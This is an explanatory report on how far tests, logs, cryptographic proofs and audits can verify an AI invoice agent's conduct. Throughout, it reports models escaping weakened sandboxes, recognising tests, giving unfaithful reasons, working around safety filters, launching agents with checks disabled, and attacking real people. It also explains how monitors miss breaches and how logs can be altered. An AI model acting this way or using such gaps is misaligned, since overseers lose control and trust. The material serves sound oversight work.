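The 95% means that an agent with a breach rate above the limit would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, not that an agent with a clean run has a 95% chance of being safe. If 20 vendors each submitted an agent that broke a limit once in 3,333 invoices, about one would pass all 10,000 trials by luck. A vendor with a single such agent could also pass by luck if it could retake the test and report only its best run.

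One breach in the 10,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 2,100. If whoever checks the logs catches only 60% of breaches, the limit with none detected becomes 3/(0.6n), or 1 in 2,000 for 10,000 trials. When the UK's AI Security Institute counts attempts by models to cheat in its tests, it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

Some bounds allow a certain rate of failure, such as the error rate of software that reads scans. Testing these takes far more trials, because the tester has to distinguish an acceptable rate from a slightly worse one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) describes a simulation in which robots planned to pass too close to each other in 45% of ordinary runs. It calculates that ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about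 22,942 trials, but the experiment was limited to 40.

### Trials that fail together

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the firm made its 10,000 invoices by changing the names and amounts on 100 templates. If the agent's mistakes depend on the template, the firm has effectively run only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is 3%.

Breaches in real use also tend to cluster. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so wording that causes a breach in one copy will probably do so in the rest, and a criminal who finds it can send it to every firm that uses the model. An average of 300 breaches in a million payments could mean that breaches happen at a steady rate, or that there are none for a year and then 300 in an afternoon.

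The same problem affects safeguards that are meant to back each other up. Suppose the agent checks that a supplier is on the approved list and that a manager has approved the payment, and each check fails once in 100 invoices. Both fail together once in 10,000 invoices if the failures are independent, but once in 100 if a single forged email defeats both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract version of this case to show why a limit on the average failure rate is not enough.

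To test whether an agent could complete a long, dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, evaluators divide the task into stages and start the agent at the beginning of each one. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If a failure in real use would send the agent back to the start, evaluators can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts. An agent that can save its files and try again later is closer to the second case.

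Both figures also assume that no stage would be easier for the agent in real use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this assumption.

### Matching the test to real use

Wang and colleagues explain that this match is easier to achieve for software with a single task, because evaluators know what it is supposed to do, can define the range of inputs it will receive, and can repeat one another's tests. A general-purpose model has no fixed task or range of inputs. The invoice agent falls in between. The firm knows exactly what counts as a breach, but strangers can put anything in the emails the agent reads, and a test built from past invoices will include few of the new tricks they try.

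A tester can partly make up for this by creating the rare situations in which a breach is most likely. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes such a test at Anthropic. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something outside it that would help the model finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave there much less often than earlier models did.

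Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with results from tests in a weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The first two rates are probably lower than Siren's "fifth to a third" because they count only cases where a model used what it found outside, not every case where it reached out.

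The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%. Distinguishing a gap that small from random variation would require testing each model on roughly 60,000 scenarios.

The 3.1% figure estimates how often Mythos 5.2 breaks out of its sandbox when testers give it an opening, not how often it does so in ordinary jobs. If one real job in 10,000 has such an opening, the model would take it about 3 times in a million jobs, and Mythos 5 about 39 times. A test on ordinary jobs would need millions of them to measure rates this low, so weakening the sandbox saves a great deal of work. But someone still has to estimate how common real openings are, and the staged ones have to resemble them for the result to carry over.

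The instructions and software around a model also change its conduct. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures cut how often models reached outside their sandbox by up to 96%. They described the sandbox and its rules to the model, gave it a way to report holes, and used software that checks actions before they run. A firm that tests a model with these measures and then uses it without them has tested a different system from the one it uses.

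### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. It makes test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

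Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 trials but considers in 960 of them that it might be under test. By the rule of three, an auditor who counts all 1,000 gets an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, while one who trusts only the other 40 gets about 7%. Excluding the 960 is probably too strict, since a model can raise the possibility of a test and then act as it would have anyway. The remaining 40 may also be unusual cases. But counting all 1,000 assumes that awareness made no difference to the model's conduct.

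Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models' awareness of being tested affects what they do. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored how strongly the awareness was connected to a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts showed such a connection, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know the audit is less reliable but can't correct for it.

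Awareness does not always make a model behave better. In the UK security exercise where Mythos 5 went beyond its scope in 9 of 43 runs, the model attempted an attack on real people who had no part in it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the investigators asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

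The investigators found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. The people in the original exercise were real, which weakens a developer's case for dismissing such a result because the model "knew it wasn't real". So a failure in a test usually deserves more weight than a pass.

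### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that passed its test but broke the rules on the road. Their software cut pollution only when it detected an emissions test. Laboratories ran cars on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, and the software identified the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running.

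In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported the emissions of three diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In September 2015, after US regulators refused to certify its next diesel models, it admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

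More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed them all. Regulators instead changed where they tested. American officials told manufacturers that they might test any car under normal driving conditions. The EU, which had been working on road tests before the scandal, required new types of car to pass one from September 2017, in addition to the laboratory test. Road tests are harder to repeat because traffic, weather and hills vary. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for measurement error and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt.

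AI testers can copy the road test by running unannounced trials drawn from real work. Volkswagen's engineers, however, wrote their cheating software on purpose, and an investigator could find it in the code. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and there may be no line of code to find. A ban on deliberate cheating, which both the US and the EU already had for cars, would not cover that case.

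Singh shows mathematically why a better test can't solve this problem. The proof considers an adversary who can tamper with an AI system's inputs and waits until the system is certified, so the model itself need not be deceptive. However many trials the test includes, the expected number of extra breaches after certification is at least H × (v − p) × (1 − γ). H is the number of uses that nobody inspects, v is the breach rate once the adversary acts, p is the normal rate, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that an honest system passes. For example, a firm might let a certified agent make 10,000 unchecked payments. If the adversary causes breaches in 1% of them, the normal rate is zero, and honest agents pass 95% of the time, the firm should expect at least 95 breaches.

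The result holds only if the adversary can tell when certification has happened, nobody can withdraw the certificate, and nobody checks the system afterwards. Singh also tested it on simulated systems. In a test with an AI agent doing banking tasks, waiting for the certificate led to about two extra security violations in every four tasks. In another experiment, a language model acting as the adversary got only unreliable hints about whether certification had happened. Its estimate of the probability that the system had been certified was 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

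### Which rules lose more

Design approval and conduct rules rely on the same tests, so anything that weakens a test weakens both. The effect on approval is greater if the authority decides once and doesn't monitor the agent afterward, because that decision depends entirely on predicting conduct from a test. Under a conduct rule, a test result is only the first evidence. If the agent later pays a stranger, the log will be evidence of a breach even if the agent did well in testing.

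An approval regime can get the same benefit by continuing to check after release, as the EU now does with cars. In Singh's experiments, a monitor that kept checking the agents and could permanently withdraw their permission cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the adversary knew how the monitor worked. The agents also carried out fewer tasks, because those that lost permission had to stop.

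Conduct rules lose this advantage when the first breach would be a disaster. After 10,000 payments without a breach, the rule of three still puts the upper limit on the breach rate at about three in 10,000. If the bank blocks unapproved payments above $5,000, three breaches would cost the firm at most $15,000, and the firm can reasonably go ahead. The same odds would be unacceptable for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. An authority has a better reason to test such a model before release, and to test what it can do as well as what it tends to do. Its tendencies matter less if it lacks the knowledge to help. Evaluation awareness is a problem for capability tests too, because a model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it.

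Monitoring agents in use also supplies far more trials than a laboratory can. If 3,000 firms use the same agent and each makes 1,000 payments a month, one month produces 3 million payments. That is enough to support a limit of one breach per million payments if all 3 million are made without a breach and the payments are independent. Somebody has to keep the logs, pool them and spot the breaches. Updating the model or its instructions weakens the evidence, because the earlier payments are evidence about the new version only if it behaves like the old one.

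Large-scale monitoring can reveal conduct that a smaller test would probably miss. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very occasionally, launching other agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test of 3,000 runs would find no such case about 74% of the time. The monitoring found no case of the model deliberately underperforming or plotting to evade oversight, but this shows only that none was detected. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 among the best of its models at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

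Developers often have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that such monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review before harm occurs, but that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. The institute's tests of models before release suggest that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. This trend affects the firm's $5,000 limit less than it would affect a ban on deception, because ordinary software can compare a payment with an approval without reading the model's reasoning.

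## Records that show what a system did

Software can compare a payment with an approval only if somebody recorded both. An outsider repeating the comparison also needs a reason to trust the records, because the firm that would be penalized for a breach usually keeps them.

### What to record, and who should write it

For invoice 119, the $7,400 bill from Birch Freight, a usable record covers six things.

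| What to record | Entry for invoice 119 | Best writer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The email and invoice the agent read | The firm's mail server |
| Model version | The model, its instructions and its list of tools | The software around the model |
| Permissions | The supplier list and payment limit in force at that moment | The finance department's system |
| Tool call | The request to pay Birch Freight $7,400 | The software around the model |
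| Human approval | The manager, amount, invoice and time | An approval system the agent can't write to |
| Outcome | The money that left the account | The bank |

An auditor can't tell whether a payment made in May was allowed unless the records include the supplier list in force at the time. If the records omit the model version, a firm that discovers a faulty agent can't tell which other payments the same version made.

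The last column matters because a record is weak evidence if its writer gains from a false entry. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only after someone specifies the policy, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and how to decide whether the claim is true. Zhao gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The checkable version covers emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March, and says that each must have a prior approval that names the recipient and the attachment and is stored on an authorisation server separate from the agent.

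For one of these emails, the agent's log, the server's approval and the mail gateway's delivery record match. For another, sent to a press address, the agent logged a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, but the server held no approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim for all of March. A third email was sent during an hour for which the firm lost the server's log while moving its storage, so the verdict on it is "undecidable".

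Supporting the claim that a system sent no forbidden emails takes evidence about every email, but a single forbidden email disproves it. A firm with something to hide would therefore prefer a missing log to a complete one. Zhao addresses this by reporting the missing log as a record-keeping failure in itself, but not as proof that a forbidden email was sent.

### A hash chain over three payments

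A firm could also alter its log after a breach. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns any data into a number of fixed length. The hash of each entry depends on that entry and on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. A toy version of H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the payment in dollars, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997, starting from h_0 = 0. Suppose the agent paid Birch Freight $7,400 without approval, and somebody later changes the amount to $4,700 to bring it under the $5,000 limit.

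| Entry | Original payment | Hash | Altered payment | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harlow Paper, $3,200 | 209 | Harlow Paper, $3,200 | 209 |
| 2 | Birch Freight, $7,400 | 918 | Birch Freight, $4,700 | 212 |
| 3 | Harlow Paper, $1,150 | 695 | Harlow Paper, $1,150 | 743 |

The original second hash comes from 31 × 209 + 7,400 = 13,879, which leaves a remainder of 918. Changing the second payment changes that hash. The third hash then changes too, although the third payment is the same, and so would every later hash.

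The toy function is too weak for real use, since a payment of $4,409 would also give 918. Real logs hash the whole entry with a function such as SHA-256. It has about 10^77 possible outputs, and nobody has published two inputs that produce the same one. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a working audit log in a memory system for agents. The log's checker recomputes the SHA-256 hashes in order, and the check fails at the first mismatch.

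Somebody who controls the whole log can still change entry 2, recompute the later hashes and present 209, 212 and 743 as the original chain, and the checker would find nothing wrong. But if the firm gave the original final hash, 695, to its bank or auditor on the day, the change can be detected because the rewritten chain ends in 743. The bank or auditor needs only that one number and never sees the payments. A copy on the firm's own computer is much weaker, since anyone who can rewrite the log can probably rewrite the copy. SuperLocalMemory keeps such a copy, which helps detect a log that has been cut short, but according to its documentation this is no substitute for a remote anchor. An outside copy protects only the entries made before it was lodged, so a firm that lodges a hash every Friday can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last one.

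### Payments that never reached the log

A hash chain can't prove that nothing was left out. If the software never logs the payment to Birch Freight, the log contains only the two payments to Harlow Paper, with hashes of 209 and 650. The firm gives the last hash, 650, to its auditor, and every check passes.

Zhao proves the general point by imagining two months with identical logs. In one month, the agent also made a forbidden payment that it didn't record. An auditor who has only the log can't tell the months apart, so can't certify either. Signatures don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

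The remedy is a second record from a source the agent can't influence. For payments, the firm already has its bank statement. An auditor can compare it with the log to find payments missing from the log and entries for payments that were never made. The ban on sending data outside the firm is harder to check because the firm has to route all outgoing traffic through a gateway that keeps its own log. Even then, comparing the two logs won't reveal traffic that bypassed the gateway.

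Software can also "fail closed", meaning it doesn't act until it has stored the record. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines this approach for agents. Failing closed protects the evidence, but a full disk would stop the firm from paying anyone. SuperLocalMemory's designers made the opposite choice for their copy of the latest hash. If the system can't save the copy, it records the failure and continues.

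### Attestation

The firm can record which closed model it requested, but it has to trust the developer about which one answered. The developer could save money by secretly using a smaller model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service could substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the reply on its way to the customer.

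Attestation is cryptographic evidence that particular software ran on particular hardware. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. When the server starts, the chip checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, then loads software into a protected area that even the server's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip hashes that software and signs the hash. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software the developer promised to run. If that software also checks the hash of the model's weights, the customer learns which model it loaded.

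Benchmarks on Nvidia's H100 chip have generally found that this slows typical language-model requests by less than 10%. The larger drawback is the trust it requires. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation makes the customer depend on the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Ansari's hardware paper gives reason for caution, because researchers repeatedly found ways into Intel's SGX, an earlier protected area for ordinary processors, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Attestation also works only on chips built for it. Large models run across many chips, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that protection on AI chips did not yet cover such workloads, though Nvidia had suggested that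 its next generation would add it.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which only servers proven trustworthy can read a customer's data. But when Ansari checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026, none offered customers this kind of proof, called attestation, through their ordinary model services. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the technology exists. Regulators who want attestation may therefore have to ask for it.

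### Zero-knowledge proofs of computation

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer produces a proof that the committed model computes that answer from that input. The proof system turns the computation into a very large set of equations and tests them at random points, where a false answer would almost certainly fail. The customer checks the proof with ordinary software and learns nothing more about the weights. The customer still has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof.

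Until recently, such proofs took too much computation to be practical. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A year later, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The hardware and methods differ, but the improvement is still huge. In the same month, Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles a 400-billion-parameter model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, put its overhead at 70 to 95 times. As recently as September, Ansari had placed such proofs in a category that needs roughly 5 to 10 years of research, which already looks too pessimistic.

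Solberg compares the two newest systems in detail.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
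| Checks random choice of words | Yes | No |

Each Sable proof leaks a little about the model's weights, so Sable isn't a zero-knowledge system, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditors of open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of the reply.

Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies from run to run. The proofs cover what customers receive only if the developer serves them that version. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the ordinary version only 86.3% of the time. However, Sable's versions of two other models scored within 2 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

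Another approach is to check random parts of the ordinary computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that its method needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a 7-billion-parameter model's computation, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. Song also uses sampling, but the default settings would let a developer skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6.

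Even a perfect proof covers only what the model computed. For invoice 119, it would establish that this model, given this email and these instructions, asked for a $7,400 payment, but not that the email was genuine, that a manager had approved the payment or that the bank made it. Song's protocol likewise does not protect against false information from outside tools. The bank statement is better evidence about the payment limit and costs almost nothing.

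Proofs are more useful for occasional checks on the developer. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proving 3 million payments a month would cost $192,000 and produce more than 400 terabytes of proofs. But if a developer substituted a cheaper model in 1% of requests, a customer who demanded proofs for 300 random requests would have about a 95% chance of detecting the substitution, at a cost of $19. A closed model would need a proof system that hides the weights, and the developer must send its answers before it learns which ones the customer will check.

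### Hardware that measures training

Special hardware could also check the figures that developers report under a compute threshold. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, through which all data to and from the chip must pass. This "guarantee processor" could count operations and combine its count with those of other chips into one signed statement. The statement could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a set number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure to outsiders. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe the signing key.

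Nobody has built this yet. Ansari's hardware paper reports estimates that developing this type of hardware would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take 4 more years for enough chips to have it. The extra silicon would cost little. An alternative design, with thousands of small security circuits on the chip, would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. But everyone who relied on the count would have to trust that the design, the factory and the enclosure were secure, possibly against an attack by a government.

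The count would also omit any chip without the device. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, monitoring known chips remains feasible but finding hidden ones does not. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. This gap is minor for a domestic law aimed at a few large companies, which would struggle to hide their main data centres, but it would be serious for a treaty between rival states.

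Inspectors could instead check training by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between saves. An inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns the training for each and compares the results with the saved copies. According to Ansari, such protocols still need research.

### Why a second run may differ

The agent may act differently if the firm gives it invoice 119 again to settle a dispute. Most models choose each token partly at random, so an exact repeat needs the same random numbers. The supplier list may also have changed, and the developer may have withdrawn the model.

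Rounding can change the result even with the same model, inputs and random numbers. Computers store fractions and very large numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. The order in a model's calculations depends partly on how the server groups requests, so another customer's traffic can affect the answer. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change a close choice between two tokens, and Solberg notes that one changed token changes everything that follows.

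Some methods compare two runs while allowing for small numerical differences. Song points out that the checker needs the weights, the full input and the random seed. The firm has all three for its open-weight agent if it recorded the seed. For the closed model, only the developer or an auditor with special access could make the comparison.

An auditor can find out whether the agent broke a limit by checking the stored log against the three conditions, which gives the same result every time and doesn't require rerunning the model. Rerunning the agent helps show why it paid and whether it would do so again. To learn this, the firm should run the invoice many times and treat the results as it would those of any other test.

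### Stated reasons and real causes

Suppose the agent's reasoning text in the log for invoice 119 includes the sentence "The manager approved this by phone." The log proves that the model produced those words, but not that the manager phoned or that a belief about a phone call led to the payment.

Models can give reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. In a 2023 study that Ansari cites, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

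Access to the reasoning also varies. When Ansari looked in May 2026, Anthropic could return a model's full reasoning text, while OpenAI gave customers only summaries. Anthropic and Google also sign reasoning that their models will need again later in a task, so that their systems can detect tampering. A misleading explanation can still have a valid signature.

Investigators should still keep a model's reasoning text where they can, because it may help them find other evidence. If the text mentions a phone call, they can ask the manager and check the phone records.

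### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the Act does not specify what the logs must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, they must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

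The duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring. As Zhao notes, the amending regulation of July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule.

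Paying suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 12 doesn't apply to either invoice agent. It will apply to a hiring tool, but following it may not be enough to settle a dispute. Zhao objects that the article requires recording without specifying which records would prove a particular claim or who must write them. A firm could comply by keeping a log that its agent's own software writes, and that log would have the gaps described above. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits and stay alert to over-reliance on it, and a list of clicks on "approve" doesn't show that they can do either.

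Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026 a European standard on logging was awaiting approval, and an international one had reached its final draft. *No Decision Without a Record* cites two drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. One is for a common log format for AI agents, and the other is for receipts that record approvals, refusals and completed actions.

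### Privacy, trade secrets and the cost of keeping records

A complete log of the invoice agents would contain suppliers' bank details, prices and private emails. A log from a medical chatbot would be far more sensitive. European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and in some cases lets people demand its deletion. A hash chain makes deletion awkward, because removing an entry invalidates every later hash.

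The firm can avoid this conflict by storing each document separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the document and leave the chain intact. Someone could recover a bank account number from a plain hash by trying every possible number, so the software should add a long random value before hashing and delete that value with the document. After that, though, nobody can use the hash to find out what the document said. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on who may see them and for how long. For the payment limit, that means suppliers, amounts, approvals and times, but not the text of every email.

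Deleting logs too early destroys evidence. Ansari found that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and let approved customers opt out of retention altogether. Anthropic did not notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police for 72 days, by which time a 30-day log would have been gone. Even the EU's six months may be too short, since Anthropic did not find one of its cybersecurity incidents, from January, until August. The retention period should be longer than breaches usually take to surface, and a firm that finds a breach should suspend deletion.

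If each payment generates 20 kilobytes of records, 3 million payments generate 60 gigabytes, which cost less than $2 a month to store at typical cloud prices. Most of the expense of keeping records comes from protecting them against thieves, matching them with other records and searching them when a court asks. Detailed logging is therefore easier to justify for an agent that moves money than for one that suggests meeting titles.

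Trade secrets are an obstacle mainly when the evidence concerns the model. A developer may reasonably refuse to publish a model's weights or hidden instructions. It has less reason to object to an auditor seeing a list of payments, which reveals almost nothing about how the model works. Enforcing a limit on outcomes therefore requires the developer to disclose fewer secrets than enforcing a rule about training or design.

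### Where the model makes a difference

The bank statement, the approvals and the hash chain work the same way for both invoice agents, and would also work for a neural network of a new design or a human clerk. Whether Article 12 applies likewise depends on how someone uses a system, regardless of its size.

Open weights make it easier for a firm to prove which model ran. The firm can hash the file that contains the model and store the hash in its log. For a closed model, it needs attestation, a cryptographic proof or trust in the developer.

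Larger models take longer to prove, but proving time can grow much more slowly than model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, found that a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long to prove for a 512-token test, not counting the initial commitment to its weights. Architecture also affects how hard a model is to prove. Solberg had to add new components to Sable for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and reports that attention accounts for about half of the work at 16,384 tokens. A law that demanded a proof for every answer would therefore favour architectures for which somebody had already built an efficient prover, while a law that required payment logs to match bank statements would not.

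## Independent audits

Someone outside the firm needs to compare its log with its bank statement, because others have little reason to trust the firm's own comparison. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. They want such audits for frontier AI developers, but the steps are the same for the firm with the invoice agents.

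### From claim to consequence

An audit needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Suppose a firm claims that from January to March neither of its two AI agents paid more than $5,000 without prior approval. The audit then has to cover both agents, all three months and every bank account the agents could access. If the firm alone decides what the audit covers, it can leave out an account where something went wrong.

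The auditor gets statements directly from the bank and approvals directly from the system that stores them. Software can compare the two for every payment, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. Suppose 39,998 of 40,000 payments pass, one payment of $7,400 went out before the manager approved it, and the approval record for another large payment is missing. The auditor would find that the claim is false and that the firm failed to keep a record.

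The firm should be able to correct factual errors before publication but not change the auditor's conclusion. The auditor might send the full report to the firm's directors and a shorter one to its customers. An insurer could then raise the firm's premium or a regulator could investigate, but if nobody acts on the report, the firm can carry on as before.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion even though one took much more on trust than the other. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

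| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company supplies | The claims about those systems hold up, if the company's information was accurate | Best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | The company's wider practices also hold up, with less taken on trust | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
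| AAL-3 | Checks still more directly, across the company's systems and processes | Much the same with fewer assumptions, but deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods meant to withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

An auditor can sometimes reach a high level of assurance about a simple bound with little work. To rule out deception about payments, the auditor would compare the firm's log with its bank statements, then establish that the agents had no access to another account, which the firm's banks and tax records could help to show. An AI developer's claims about training, security and the behaviour of unreleased models are harder to check because banks keep no record of those things.

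An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding expire automatically if any of those conditions stops holding. They call for periodic reviews of things that change slowly (such as management), extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

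Their framework covers developers of closed frontier models but not companies that only deploy other people's models. They argue that an audit of a deployer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. This requirement is reasonable for a medical chatbot, because its deployer can't easily find the model's hidden faults, but it is too strong for the $5,000 limit, because a bank that refuses unapproved payments does so regardless of which model requested them.

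Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would gain from a larger market for audits. Co-authors Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a company-level regime in 2025 that would need someone to do these audits. According to the paper, not all of its co-authors endorse every claim.

### What querying a model can and can't reveal

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. This is enough to find many breaches. An evaluator who gets instructions for a weapon from a model, for example, needs no further access to prove the breach. But a clean result doesn't prove that there are no breaches, because the evaluator tests only a sample of questions and the model may have detected the test and behaved differently. Customer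 access also doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally.

Access to the weights allows stronger tests. If a model answers chemistry questions badly, an evaluator can train it briefly on a few correct answers. If its score on other questions then jumps, it probably had the knowledge already, but its earlier answers didn't reflect it. The tools that read a model's internal states for signs of evaluation awareness also need this access. A developer can run such tests for an evaluator without handing over the weights, but the evaluator then has to trust that the developer ran them properly.

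Neither kind of access shows whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model, or what staff did when an alarm went off. An auditor needs documents for that, such as incident reports, training records and decision minutes. Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

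In a recent case, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its expertise in external testing, but its point about timing holds regardless.

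Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR used this access to assess the risks from AI agents working inside the four companies.

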